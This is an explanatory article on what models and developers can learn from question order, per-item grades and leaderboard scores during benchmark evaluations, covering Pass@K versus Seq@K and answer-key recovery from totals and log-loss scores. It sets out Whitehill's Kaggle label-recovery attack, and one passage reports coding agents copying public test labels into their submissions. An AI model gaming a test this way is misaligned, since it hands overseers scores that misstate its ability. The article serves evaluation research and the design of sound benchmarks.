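# What a model can learn from question order and grades during a benchmark evaluation

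## What information passes between a grader and a model during a test?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. For each item, an *answer key* contains a correct answer, a set of hidden software tests or a marking rubric, and a grader checks the model's output against it. The grader may be a line of code that checks whether two letters match, or a language model that judges whether a free-text answer means the same as the correct one. The share of items the model gets right is its accuracy, which people usually interpret as the ability the model had before the test began. That interpretation is only safe if no grade reached the model, or the people and programs around it, in time to be used.

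Inspect is the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In UK AISI's *Tutorial*, a run consists of a dataset of samples (each an input with a target), a "solver" that produces an answer to each input, and a "scorer" that grades the answer. One sample's input is a question about how to store passwords securely, and its target is a strong salted hashing algorithm such as Argon2. The simplest solver sends the question to the model once and uses the reply as the answer. The grade goes into a log.

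*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the exact items in a test from performance on the wider universe of similar items. A single accuracy figure can stand for either. Evaluators often want to measure performance on the wider universe, which requires assumptions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the items as independent draws from a large unseen population, then corrects for questions that were drawn together, such as several about one passage. On popular benchmarks, the corrected standard errors can be three or more times as large as the uncorrected ones.

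That is independence among the *questions*. Answers can also be independent of earlier grades, meaning that the answer to item 7 would have been the same whatever grade item 6 received. Feedback breaks this second kind of independence, but clustering doesn't, because two questions about one passage can both be hard for the same reason without any information passing between them.

### What a grade contains and when it arrives

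*Per-item feedback* is a grade or comment on one answer. It can be as brief as "wrong" or much more detailed. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a pass/fail verdict with the grader's raw diagnostics (such as a failed software test and its error trace) and with a written critique from another language model. *Aggregate feedback* is one score for many answers together, such as total accuracy.

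The timing of grades matters as much as their content. In *simultaneous grading*, all the answers are fixed before anyone sees a grade. In *sequential grading*, grades appear while later answers or attempts can still change. A test can be simultaneous within a single run but sequential over a month if somebody looks at the score, changes the system, and runs the test again.

### The stateless baseline

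In a *stateless evaluation*, the model answers each item in a fresh context (the text it has as input), and nothing carries over from other items. With its weights fixed, a language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs based only on that context, so a grade can affect an answer only if it appears there.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, write this down formally. Let $x_t$ be the item at position $t$ and $r_t$ the reward, or grade, on it. A stateless system answers according to $\pi(x_t)$. A stateful one answers according to $\pi(x_t, \mathcal{H}_{t-1})$, where $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ is the list of all earlier items and their rewards. For the stateless system the expected accuracy on $n$ items is

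$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Pr(\text{correct} \mid x_t),$$

and a sum does not care about the order of its terms. Shuffle the items, or print every grade on a screen in the next room, and the expected score stays where it was. The observed score may still wobble from run to run, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Asking again averages out some of that noise, but *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) adds a caution: repeated queries to one fixed model do not create additional independent test-takers. They do not create a better-informed one either.

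A stateless model carries nothing from one item to the next, but it can still do a lot of work within an item. It can draft an answer, criticise the draft and rewrite it several times. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) class this method as "non-streaming" in *StreamBench*, an early benchmark of learning from feedback, because each improvement stays within its own item. The model also writes the criticism itself, using nothing from the answer key.

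The baseline no longer holds if items share a context, the model has a memory, its weights are updated, it can retry after a grade, or the whole test can be resubmitted. These conditions make four rather different learners possible.

### Four learners

A model learns from grades most quickly within a single context. If a failed attempt and its grade stay in the conversation, the next attempt depends on both, with no change to the weights. Inspect's standard agent gets one submission per task by default, but a tester can allow more. The task's own scorer then checks each submission, and the model continues if it was wrong, according to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documentation. The scorer that produces the final result therefore also gives the model feedback during the test. UK AISI defends the option as realistic, since an engineer may try to fix a bug several times, using tests to check whether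 each fix worked. Some tests have retries built in. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a set of hacking challenges in which the model must find a hidden string called a flag, allows three incorrect submissions by default.

An agent with memory may start every item in a fresh context and still learn, because it stores text or files and reads them back later. Wu and colleagues write the agent's answer as

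$$\hat{y}_t = f\big(p(x_t, r(\mathcal{M})) \mid \theta\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the memory, $r$ the retriever that picks entries from it, $p$ the template that assembles the prompt, and $\theta$ the model's weights. After each answer comes a grade of 0 or 1, and the agent's designer may use it to update any of the four. (Updating $\theta$ is the expensive choice, and Wu and colleagues leave it aside.) In one of their methods the agent saves a question with its own answer only when the grade is 1, so the memory fills with worked examples that the answer key has approved.

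Memory can change later answers even when the model receives no grade. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran agents through up to 40 ordinary tasks in one session, keeping the conversation and files between tasks. In one sequence, an agent wrote a contact-fetching script that stopped at 130 records. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the same limit. Order effects are therefore separate from feedback effects, although a shared session can produce both.

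A search program learns from grades by trying many candidate systems (different prompts, tools or settings), scoring each on the same items and building on the winners. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, ran such loops for 200 rounds with up to eight candidates a round and distinguished three ways a candidate can win without being better. First, picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones. Second, more rounds of testing create more opportunities for a lucky score. Third, earlier results influence later candidates that are tested on the same data, which is *adaptivity* in the strict sense. Using fresh items in every round would fix only the third problem.

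Finally, a developer can read a score, change the system and submit again. This process is slow, but the developer can change anything, including the weights. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain that the usual guarantees that a score on a sample lies close to the true average require the model to be independent of the sample. Once a developer chooses the model in light of test scores, that independence is lost, even if nobody outside has ever seen a test item. However, they also cite an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting from ordinary use of a leaderboard.

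### One test on three schedules

An invented test has four yes/no questions about a shop's records. Question 1 asks whether a watch listed at 4500 costs less than 100 dollars, and question 3 asks the same about a ring listed at 8000. The shop stores prices in cents, so both answers are yes, but the questions never mention cents. Questions 2 and 4 are unrelated, and the answer to both is no, so the key is yes, no, yes, no. A model that assumes the prices are in dollars, and also gets question 4 wrong, answers no, no, no, yes and gets one of the four right.

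When grades come only at the end, the score is 25%, and no learner could have used the grades to improve it during the run. If all four questions shared one conversation, the model had the earlier questions as input when it reached the later ones, which may have helped or distracted it. After the run, the grades can leak the answers. "Wrong" on a yes/no question reveals the right answer, so a report that lists the grade on each question gives the full answer key to anyone who may take the test again.

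Suppose the model gets a grade after each question but no second tries. Question 1 is graded wrong. The model can't change that answer, but if it keeps the grade, it has good reason to think that the prices are in cents. Question 2 is graded right, which doesn't help with the other questions. At question 3, the stateless model still answers no, while a model with question 1 and its grade in context can answer yes. That model still gets question 4 wrong, so it scores 50%. An agent with memory also scores 50% if its note reads "prices are in cents", but stays at 25% if the note reads "question 1: yes". If the order is reversed, the model gets the ring question wrong and can use that grade to get the watch question right. The total is the same only because the grade on either price question can help with the other.

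Suppose the grader reports a total after each full submission. The first submission scores one. Four of the sixteen possible keys fit that total, one for each question that might be the right one. The learner then changes only the first answer and submits yes, no, no, yes. The total rises to two, so the answer to question 1 is yes. Next it also changes the second answer and submits yes, yes, no, yes. The total drops back to one, so the answer to question 2 is no. That was the only correct answer in the first submission, so the answers to questions 3 and 4 must both change. The fourth submission is yes, no, yes, no, and scores 100%.

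| Learner | Grades at the end | A grade after each question | A total after each submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Model in one shared context | Earlier questions, no grades | Before question 3: prices are probably in cents | Earlier answers and totals, if the conversation continues |
| Agent with memory | Its notes on earlier questions, no grades | As much of each grade as its notes preserve | Any totals it noted beside its answers |
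| Search program | Nothing until the run ends, then whatever the grader reports | The full key after one run | The full key after three totals |
| Developer | The same as the search program | The full key after one run, if the grades are visible | The full key after three totals, with patience |

A program could follow the last schedule without reading the questions. A cruder program could also score 100% by submitting all sixteen possible answer sheets and reporting the best one. That method uses selection alone, since no submission depends on an earlier grade.

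### When a gain counts

Suppose a fifth question asks about a coat listed at 6000. A learner that worked out the cents rule gets it right. The program that recovered the key by flipping answers has no information about the answer, even though it scored perfectly on the first four questions. So one test of a gain from feedback is whether it persists on items whose grades have had no influence.

That cannot be the only test, because the answer also depends on what the tester wanted to find out. If the aim was to see whether a model would suspect without help that the amounts were in cents, even a legitimate lesson from question 1 spoils the measurement. But if the aim was to predict how well an agent will serve the shop in its second week, withholding that lesson gives a figure that is too low. The general question is when a gain from feedback is part of the ability the tester wants to measure.

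Yen and colleagues argue for counting this learning, because people mostly use agents in a loop of proposal, criticism and revision, and a score from independent attempts doesn't measure how well a model revises. Asawa and colleagues measure the learning by itself. They run the same system with and without its history and define the *gain* on each item as the stateful reward minus the stateless one, which cancels out the item's difficulty. In the shop example, with a grade after each question, the gain is 1 on question 3 and 0 on the rest. Asawa and colleagues also built their tasks from scratch, because standard benchmark items are meant to be diverse and independent and so give a learner little to carry from one to the next.

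A tester can also separate learning from measurement. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026), an agent first practises by submitting up to three programs and receiving feedback, then writes a test program that runs on five hidden inputs. A tester can also give an agent experience of the work without knowledge of the grades. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of learning from experience, but with one submission per level, the agent gets no diagnostic feedback and never has access to the rubric.

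The case against counting such gains is strongest when the grade teaches the model only about the grader. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents doing scientific research, lists fitting the grader among the ways to raise a score without doing the science. Whether a rule makes this easy also depends on the items. Three wrong submissions in a hacking challenge reveal very little, because the flag is a long string and each rejected guess rules out only that one string. On the shop's yes/no questions, a single retry after each wrong answer would let any program score 100%.

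## How much of the answer key does a grade reveal?

Information theory puts a rejected guess at a hacking flag and a rejected answer to a yes/no question on one scale. Galvin (2014), in *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, starts from the idea of surprise: an event of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of it. A certain event carries none, a fair coin flip carries one bit, and the surprises of independent events add up. The *entropy* of an unknown quantity $X$ is the average surprise of learning its value:

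$$H(X) = \sum_x -p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

The entropy of $N$ equally likely values is $\log_2 N$ bits, the maximum for any distribution over $N$ values. If the answer is completely unknown, the key to a four-option item holds 2 bits and the key to a true/false item holds 1 bit. The key to a hundred unrelated items of the same kind holds a hundred times as much as the key to one.

### One verdict on one item

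Suppose a program guesses blindly among four options and gets a right-or-wrong verdict. With probability 1/4 the guess is right and the program gains all 2 bits. With probability 3/4 it is wrong, and the program gains only $\log_2(4/3) = 0.415$ bits, because three candidates remain. The average is

$$\tfrac14 \times 2 + \tfrac34 \times 0.415 = 0.81 \text{ bits},$$

or about 40% of the item's key.

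How much a grade reveals depends on what the model already knew. If its answer has a 90% chance of being right, the model gets 0.15 bits from a grade of "right" and 3.3 bits from "wrong", for an average of 0.47. A right-or-wrong grade can average at most one bit, and does so only when the two outcomes are equally likely. Grades therefore reveal little on average when the model finds the question easy or when its answer is a long shot, such as a guess at a flag.

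When retries are allowed on a four-option question, a blind guesser that crosses out each rejected option has a 50% chance of finding the answer within two attempts, 75% within three and 100% within four. If it instead guesses from all four options every time, its chance within $K$ attempts is $1-(3/4)^K$, which is 43.75% for two, 57.8% for three and 68.4% for four.

This arithmetic affects two measures of what a model can do with several attempts. *Pass@K* is the share of items that a model solves at least once in $K$ independent attempts without feedback. *Seq@K* is the share it solves within $K$ attempts when feedback follows each failure. On a four-option test, a program that knows nothing would score 57.8% on Pass@3 and 75% on Seq@3. (Real language models don't guess blindly, so their gap may be quite different.)

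The grades explain less of this gap than they seem to. A program that guesses A, then B, then C on a four-option question covers 75% of the possibilities without seeing any grade, and it does better than independent guessing because it never repeats an answer. From the grades, the program learns which answer was right, which helps when it must commit to one final answer or takes the same test again.

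### One total for many items

Separate verdicts on 100 true/false answers would reveal all 100 bits of the key. Suppose the grader reports only the total. There are 101 possible totals, so one report can't average more than $\log_2 101 = 6.66$ bits. But a blind guesser's totals bunch around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and a number that nearly always falls between 35 and 65 carries less than one spread evenly from 0 to 100. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space*, uses a classical bound that applies here. If $T$ takes only whole-number values and has variance $\sigma^2$, then

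$$H(T) \le \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(2\pi e\left(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}\right)\right).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 25$, the bound is 4.37 bits, less than a twentieth of the key. This is an average over the possible totals. A total of exactly 50 reveals 3.65 bits, while a total of 100 or 0 would reveal all 100 bits, since a learner who scored 0 could reverse every answer.

If the learner chooses all its submissions beforehand, each total reveals at most 4.37 bits, so it needs at least 23 totals to determine the key. A learner that adapts each submission to earlier totals can sometimes make the next total less predictable and therefore more informative. For that learner, only the 6.66-bit cap is certain to hold, which gives a minimum of 16 totals.

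Changing one answer at a time, as in the shop example, takes far more submissions than that. Erdős and Rényi (1963), in *On Two Problems of Information Theory*, describe a version in which the learner first answers "true" to everything, then switches a single answer to "false" in each later submission. The last item needs no switch, because the first total gives the number of trues. So 100 totals reveal the whole key, and the 101st submission scores 100%. The method is wasteful because each later total can only be one above or one below the first, so it carries at most one bit.

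### Five answers from four totals

Switching several answers at once does better. Erdős and Rényi give four submissions that recover any key to five true/false items. Here is how they work on one key:

| Submission | Items switched to "false" | Total right | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 | Three of the five are true |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 3 | One of items 4 and 5 is true |
| 3 | 1, 3 and 5 | 2 | Two of items 1, 3 and 5 are true, so one of items 2 and 4 is true |
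| 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 | Items 1 and 4 are both true |

Each switch loses a point if the correct answer is true and gains a point if it is false. In submission 2 the total stayed at 3, so one switch lost a point and the other gained one. In submission 4 the total fell by two, so both switches lost a point. Since item 4 is true, items 5 and 2 must be false. That leaves item 3 as the third true answer, so the key is true, false, true, true, false.

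These four submissions can identify any of the 32 possible keys. Together with the first total, each later total shows how many items are true in one of three pairs (4 and 5, 2 and 4, or 1 and 4). If any pair has zero or two true items, that determines item 4, and the pairs then determine items 1, 2 and 5. If every pair has exactly one, then either item 4 is true and items 1, 2 and 5 are false, or the reverse. The first total distinguishes these cases because it is 1 or 2 in the first and 3 or 4 in the second. Once the other four items are known, the first total also gives item 3.

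Erdős and Rényi note that there is no such saving for four items, which need four totals when the submissions are fixed in advance. The learner in the shop example needed only three because it adapted its submissions and happened to find the one correct answer early. The saving grows with the length of the test. In *On the Metric Dimension of Cartesian Products of Graphs*, Cáceres, Hernando and colleagues found by computer search that eight items need six totals and fifteen need at most ten.

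The same mathematics appears in a puzzle about coins. Some of $n$ coins are counterfeit and weigh less than the others by a known amount. A scale gives the weight of any group of coins, and so the number of counterfeits in it. The task is to identify all the counterfeits in as few weighings as possible. An item whose correct answer is "true" corresponds to a counterfeit coin. If the test allows blanks, the learner can "weigh" a group of items by answering "true" to those and leaving the others blank. If it doesn't, the learner can answer "false" to the others and use one extra submission of "true" throughout to find the total number of true answers, which is enough to calculate the number in the group.

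Three weighings are enough for four coins: coins 1, 2 and 3, then 1, 3 and 4, then 1, 2 and 4. Splitting 100 coins into 25 groups of four would therefore take 75 weighings. Lindström's *On a Combinatorial Problem in Number Theory* (1965) gives a scheme that needs far fewer, with weighings that overlap across the whole collection. As Kjos-Hanssen states the result, $m$ weighings can handle as many coins as there are ones in the binary forms of the numbers from 1 to $m$. For $m=3$ those forms are 1, 10 and 11, which contain four ones. For $m=39$ the count is 100. So with the extra submission, 40 totals are enough for a 100-item true/false key, compared with 100 totals for the method that switches one answer at a time.

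As $n$ grows, the minimum number of totals approaches

$$\frac{2n}{\log_2 n}.$$

Galvin explains the factor of 2 in the formula. Blind totals mostly fall in a range whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so each one carries about $\log_2\sqrt{n}$ bits, or half of $\log_2 n$. Dividing the key's $n$ bits by that gives $2n/\log_2 n$ submissions. Erdős and Rényi proved that no set of submissions fixed in advance can do better for large $n$, and Lindström and, independently, Cantor and Mills found schemes that do as well. At $n=100$ the formula gives about 30, but this is only a rough guide because the formula describes the limit as $n$ grows.

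Jiang and Polyanskii (2017), in *On the metric dimension of Cartesian powers of a graph*, proved the corresponding result for items with $q$ options, which require about $2n/\log_q n$ totals. A long four-option test therefore needs roughly twice as many totals as a true/false test of the same length. The paper connects the problem to a version of the game Mastermind in which the player submits all guesses before getting any feedback and learns only how many positions match in each.

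A learner can make all these submissions before it receives the first total, so grading them all at once doesn't protect the key if the learner may submit once more afterwards.

### When the score is a decimal number

Some contests ask for probabilities instead of answers and score them by *log-loss*, which is the average over all items of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the contestant gave to the correct label. A perfect score is zero. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) showed that a contestant can choose the probabilities so that one score reveals several labels.

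The paper's smallest example has two items and three possible labels, here called A, B and C. For item 1 the contestant gives A a probability of $e^{-2}$, B a probability of $e^{-1}$ and C the rest. For item 2 the probabilities are $e^{-8}$, $e^{-4}$ and the rest. Depending on the correct label, item 1 adds 2, 1 or 0.70 to the sum and item 2 adds 8, 4 or 0.02. The score is half the sum, and all nine possible keys give different scores:

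| | Item 2 is A | Item 2 is B | Item 2 is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Item 1 is A** | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| **Item 1 is B** | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| **Item 1 is C** | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

A score of 3 is possible only if the answer to item 1 is A and the answer to item 2 is B. The contestant can choose probabilities that give each combination of answers a different score, without looking at the items.

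With unlimited precision, one log-loss score can reveal any number of labels. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this with prime numbers. For five true/false items, the method needs one log-loss score, whereas accuracy would take four totals. The contestant gives "true" the probabilities 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12, which are $p/(1+p)$ for the first five primes. Undoing the average and the logarithm, then multiplying by a known constant, gives the product of the primes whose items are true. If the product is 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, then items 2, 3 and 5 are true.

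Rounding limits how much of the answer key a grade reveals. If the grader rounded to whole numbers, 1.01 and 0.51 would both become 1, and two possible keys would look the same. Each new three-label item triples the number of possible keys while the range of scores stays the same, so the scores get closer together. Contest sites often don't allow probabilities below a minimum such as $10^{-15}$, which caps the loss on one item at about 34.5. For $m$ items with $c$ labels each, Whitehill proved that the two closest scores can't be more than about $34.5/(c^m-1)$ apart. For ten three-label items, that is roughly 0.0006. Whitehill found usable probabilities for six items at a time, with a gap of 0.0015, but never for seven.

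### The contest demonstration

Whitehill tried the method in a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants had to sort cervical scans into three categories. In the first stage, Kaggle allowed five submissions a day and reported the log-loss on all 512 test images without added noise.

In each submission, Whitehill entered the labels already recovered, used the coded probabilities for a few new images, and gave the three categories equal probabilities on all the others. The images with equal probabilities added a known amount to the loss. A program subtracted that amount, tried every possible labelling of the new images (729 for a batch of six), and kept the one that best fitted the score. The first two submissions probed one image each, the next thirty probed four each, and the rest probed six each.

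With a batch of only six images in an average over 512, converting the score back to those six multiplies any rounding error by about 85. If the site rounds to five decimal places, the error after conversion is at most about 0.0004. This is less than half of the 0.0015 gap, so the method can still tell neighbouring keys apart.

Whitehill worked out all 512 labels in fewer than 100 submissions without training a classifier, which gave a log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants. A batch of six labels carries 9.5 bits of information, whereas a single accuracy score on the same 512 images could have given a blind guesser at most about 5.5 bits.

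The second stage used a larger test set that included the same 512 images, and for about two weeks the leaderboard still ranked contestants on those alone. The final ranking used the whole set. Whitehill had entered equal probabilities, which carry no information, for the remaining three quarters and dropped to 225th. A quarter of the key was still enough to place the submission ahead of more than 600 contestants.

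### Partial scoring, rounding and noise

Contests more often score only a subset of the test items during the competition. A contestant can find a secret subset if it stays the same. Whitehill's method starts with equal probabilities on every item and changes them on one. If the score moves away from $\log c$, that item is in the subset, and the size of the change helps show how many items the subset contains. The contestant then probes in batches as before, but must also work out which of the probed items count. Labels outside the subset stay hidden no matter how precisely the score is reported, because changing the probabilities on those items never affects it.

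Whitehill simulated this on 2,048 items, each with one of three possible labels. Only 512 of the items counted toward the grade. The simulation was run 100 times at each level of rounding. Random guessing would get about 33.3% of the labels right.

| Decimal places in the reported score | Labels inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

So rounding to one decimal place removed most of the leak, at the price of a leaderboard that can't separate close competitors.

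More submissions can make up for limited precision. On an ordinary computer, Aggarwal and colleagues could reliably recover up to ten true/false labels from one log-loss score. With one submission for every five labels, they recovered all 25,000 labels in a set of film reviews using 53 milliseconds of computation. But that requires 5,000 submissions, which would take more than two and a half years at five a day.

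Adding noise to scores works much like rounding them. A follow-up paper, *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021), proves that one score guarantees exact recovery of the key only if the scores a submission would get under any two possible keys differ by at least twice the largest error. In theory a contestant can spread the scores far enough apart however large the error, but this takes numbers too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. In the group's earlier simulations, raising the noise from 0.01 to 1 cut the number of labels recoverable from one score from twelve to six. The follow-up recommends noise calibrated to protect individual labels and extends the attack to several other loss functions. A key can also be recovered from *AUC*, which measures how well a contestant ranks positive items above negative ones. *On Primes,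 Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) describes an earlier attack that does this with at most two submissions per label.

### What recovery requires, and what it leaves out

These methods help a learner only if it can submit again after seeing a score. On a test with a single submission, the learner gets the 4.4 bits in a total score too late to change an answer. The questions must also stay the same, because a recovered label is useless on a different question.

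To reveal much of the answer key, the scores must be exact or nearly so. If a test has 1,000 true/false items and the grader rounds accuracy to the nearest whole percent, changing one answer will usually leave the reported score unchanged, and the most information one report can give falls from about 6.0 bits to 2.7. A language model used as the grader can add noise if it judges the same free-text answer differently on different days. Free-text items are also harder to attack because a learner can't find the right answer by reversing a wrong one.

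These conditions apply to recovering the key exactly, but a cheat doesn't need the exact key. Whitehill cites an attack by Blum and Hardt that combines the information revealed by many submissions and aims only to beat chance.

A model can recover or copy an answer key without any ability at the task. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) describes coding agents that could read the labels of the public test data directly. On a task to recognise old Japanese cursive characters, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the labels into its submission and scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.00 on the private data. When the prompt also mentioned a held-out test, the agent decided not to train on the labels but still copied them into its submission, and it scored 0.01 on the private data.

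But a model that copies the answer key may still have the ability being tested. On a Russian text-normalisation task in the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also copied the public answers and scored 1.00, but it scored 0.97 on the private data too. The public score was the same in both cases, so only the private data could distinguish them. Whitehill concludes that organisers should rank contestants only on items that never contributed to a reported score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on an abstract-puzzle contest, describes such a split, with 120 tasks for the leaderboard during the contest and another 120 for the final scores.

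## Does retrying with feedback measure the same ability as retrying without it?

A program that guesses blindly can use a rejection only to rule out an answer, so the difference between its Seq@K and Pass@K is easy to calculate. A language model could gain far more from a rejection, since a failed test may show it what it misunderstood, but it could also gain less, since it may repeat a rejected answer.

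Yen and colleagues define both measures with one formula. Let $V_i(y)$ be 1 if output $y$ passes item $i$ and 0 if it fails, and let $Y_{i,t}$ be the model's attempt number $t$ at that item. On a benchmark of $N$ items, each measure equals

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le t\le K}V_i(Y_{i,t})\right].$$

The maximum is 1 if any of the $K$ attempts passes. The measures differ only in what the model has as input when it makes an attempt:

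$$\text{Pass@}K:\; Y_{i,t}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)\qquad\qquad \text{Seq@}K:\; Y_{i,t}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i,H_{i,t-1}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the item and $H_{i,t-1}$ is the list of earlier attempts at that item, with the feedback on each. The list is empty at the first attempt, so Pass@1 and Seq@1 measure the same thing.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving an item from scratch. Its Pass@3 on that item is $1-0.8^3$, or 48.8%. If feedback raises its chance to 50% on the second and third attempts, its Seq@3 is $1-0.8\times0.5\times0.5$, or 80%. But if the model repeats its first wrong answer after every rejection, its Seq@3 is only 20%, lower than the 48.8% it would get without feedback.

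Yen and colleagues give an example of both kinds of model from HumanEval Pro, a coding benchmark. The item asks for a function that detects a negative bank balance and a second function that runs the check on several accounts. The hidden tests call the second function `any_account_below_zero`, but the prompt mistakenly omits that name. Under Pass@5, a model would start from the same faulty prompt five times and could pass only by guessing the name. Under Seq@5, the feedback included the failed function call, including the expected name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed once, then renamed its function without changing the logic and passed. Qwen3 Coder Flash got the same feedback but failed all five times. Three of its four revisions were identical to its first attempt. In the other, its explanation mentioned the name mismatch, but the code kept the old name.

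Sonnet needed a piece of information that only the grader had, and it also needed to act on it. (Yen and colleagues found the same kind of defect in 15 of their 100 coding items and left those items out of their main coding comparisons.)

### The grader's part in "no feedback"

Pass@K also depends on the grader, even though the model never sees a grade. If a model writes five programs and one works, it gets full credit without having to identify the working one, because the grader does that. Under Seq@K the grader does this too, and it also ends the loop at the first success, so the model can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

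That second effect misled researchers for a while. Several early papers reported that language models could correct their own reasoning when asked to review it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that these experiments had used the correct labels to decide when to stop reviewing. They repeated the procedure with up to two rounds of review, first with the labels and then without them. The table covers two benchmarks, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions.

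| Model and benchmark | First answer | After review, labels stop the loop | After review, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The model revises only wrong answers when it has the labels, so its accuracy can't fall. Without the labels, it also revised correct answers, and all four scores dropped.

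Huang and colleagues then replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options not yet rejected. With five options, the first guess fixes a quarter of the errors and the second fixes a third of the rest, so two rounds halve the errors and four rounds eliminate them. Two rounds raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 91.0%. GPT-3.5's own revisions scored 1.8 points higher than random guessing, and GPT-4's scored 5.5 points lower.

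The baseline is a good check on any multiple-choice result with retries, but real models don't behave as it assumes. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts per question, with feedback after each failure. On the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and MMLU Pro, the models often kept choosing one or two options that the feedback had already rejected, rather than working through all the options as the researchers had feared.

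### Different rankings, and how far to trust them

Yen and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the two measures so far, with 16 models and 7 benchmark variants, although no benchmark included all 16 models. Two of the variants, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, test coding. AdvancedIF tests whether a model follows complicated instructions, HealthBench covers medical questions, and ResearchRubrics covers research tasks. The last two variants are parts of CLBench, one on reasoning with domain knowledge and the other on applying a system of rules.

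On AdvancedIF, the researchers showed seven models the grader's verdict on each requirement after a failure. Sonnet 4.6 came last under Pass@5, with 50%, and tied for first under Seq@5, with 100%. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7, or two items on a test of only 30. Four of the seven models solved every item under Seq@5, so the test could no longer separate them, and the smaller gap doesn't show that feedback made the models equally good.

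On HumanEval Pro, by contrast, the gap grew from 10.8 points to 51.7. Here the model saw at most two of the tests its program had failed, along with the program's output and the correct output. The scores are averages of three runs on 40 items.

| Model | Pass@5 | Seq@5, told only that it failed | Seq@5, shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
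| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the worst of the four without feedback and second best when given failed tests as feedback. Part of the explanation is that, across the two coding benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's were exact copies of the previous attempt, while Sonnet and Gemini never resubmitted the same code.

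These samples are small, but the 95% intervals for the change in the gap exclude zero on both AdvancedIF (a fall of 3.3 to 43.3 points) and HumanEval Pro (a rise of 12.5 to 52.5 points). On MBPP Pro, the gap rose from 18.5 to 31.1 points, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.4 points to a rise of 29.6, so the direction is uncertain.

Yen and colleagues also tested whether the difference matters when choosing a model. They picked the best of the four coding models on 10 calibration items, then measured how well it solved other items with feedback. On HumanEval Pro, models chosen by Pass@5 solved 70.8% of the new items on average, and models chosen by Seq@3 solved 96.8%. Calibrating with Seq@3 was also cheaper, at about $0.81 against $1.02, because a run that succeeds early costs less. This is good evidence that Pass@5 predicts Seq@5 poorly on these tasks. It can't show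 which measures ability better, because the researchers took success with feedback as the goal.

Yen and colleagues' most direct evidence that the abilities differ comes from comparing Pass@5 and Seq@5 over 26 pairs of a model and a benchmark (coding not included). The two measures have a rank correlation of 0.68, but much of that comes from the first attempt, which is the same under both. When Yen and colleagues subtracted the first attempt's score and compared only what attempts two to five added, the correlation fell to −0.08.

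That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Its 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31, which leaves room for a moderate relationship in either direction. In 11 of the 26 pairs, independent retries added nothing, usually because the items were so hard that the model almost never solved one from scratch. Those 11 pairs don't show which models benefit more from independent retries, yet their gains with feedback ranged from about 7 to 70 points. Each pair's feedback result also comes from whichever informative kind of feedback gave the highest Seq@5 on those same items, which makes the gains from feedback look somewhat larger. The data fit two separate abilities, but they would also fit one ability measured on items where Pass@5 is near zero.

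### What the feedback contained

The study's clearest result is about the content of feedback. On the domain-knowledge part of CLBench, an answer must satisfy every requirement in a marking rubric. Yen and colleagues took the later attempt that met the most requirements overall and counted how many of the requirements failed by the model's first attempt it met. The figures pool five models with 30 items each.

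| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that had not seen the rubric | 36.8% |
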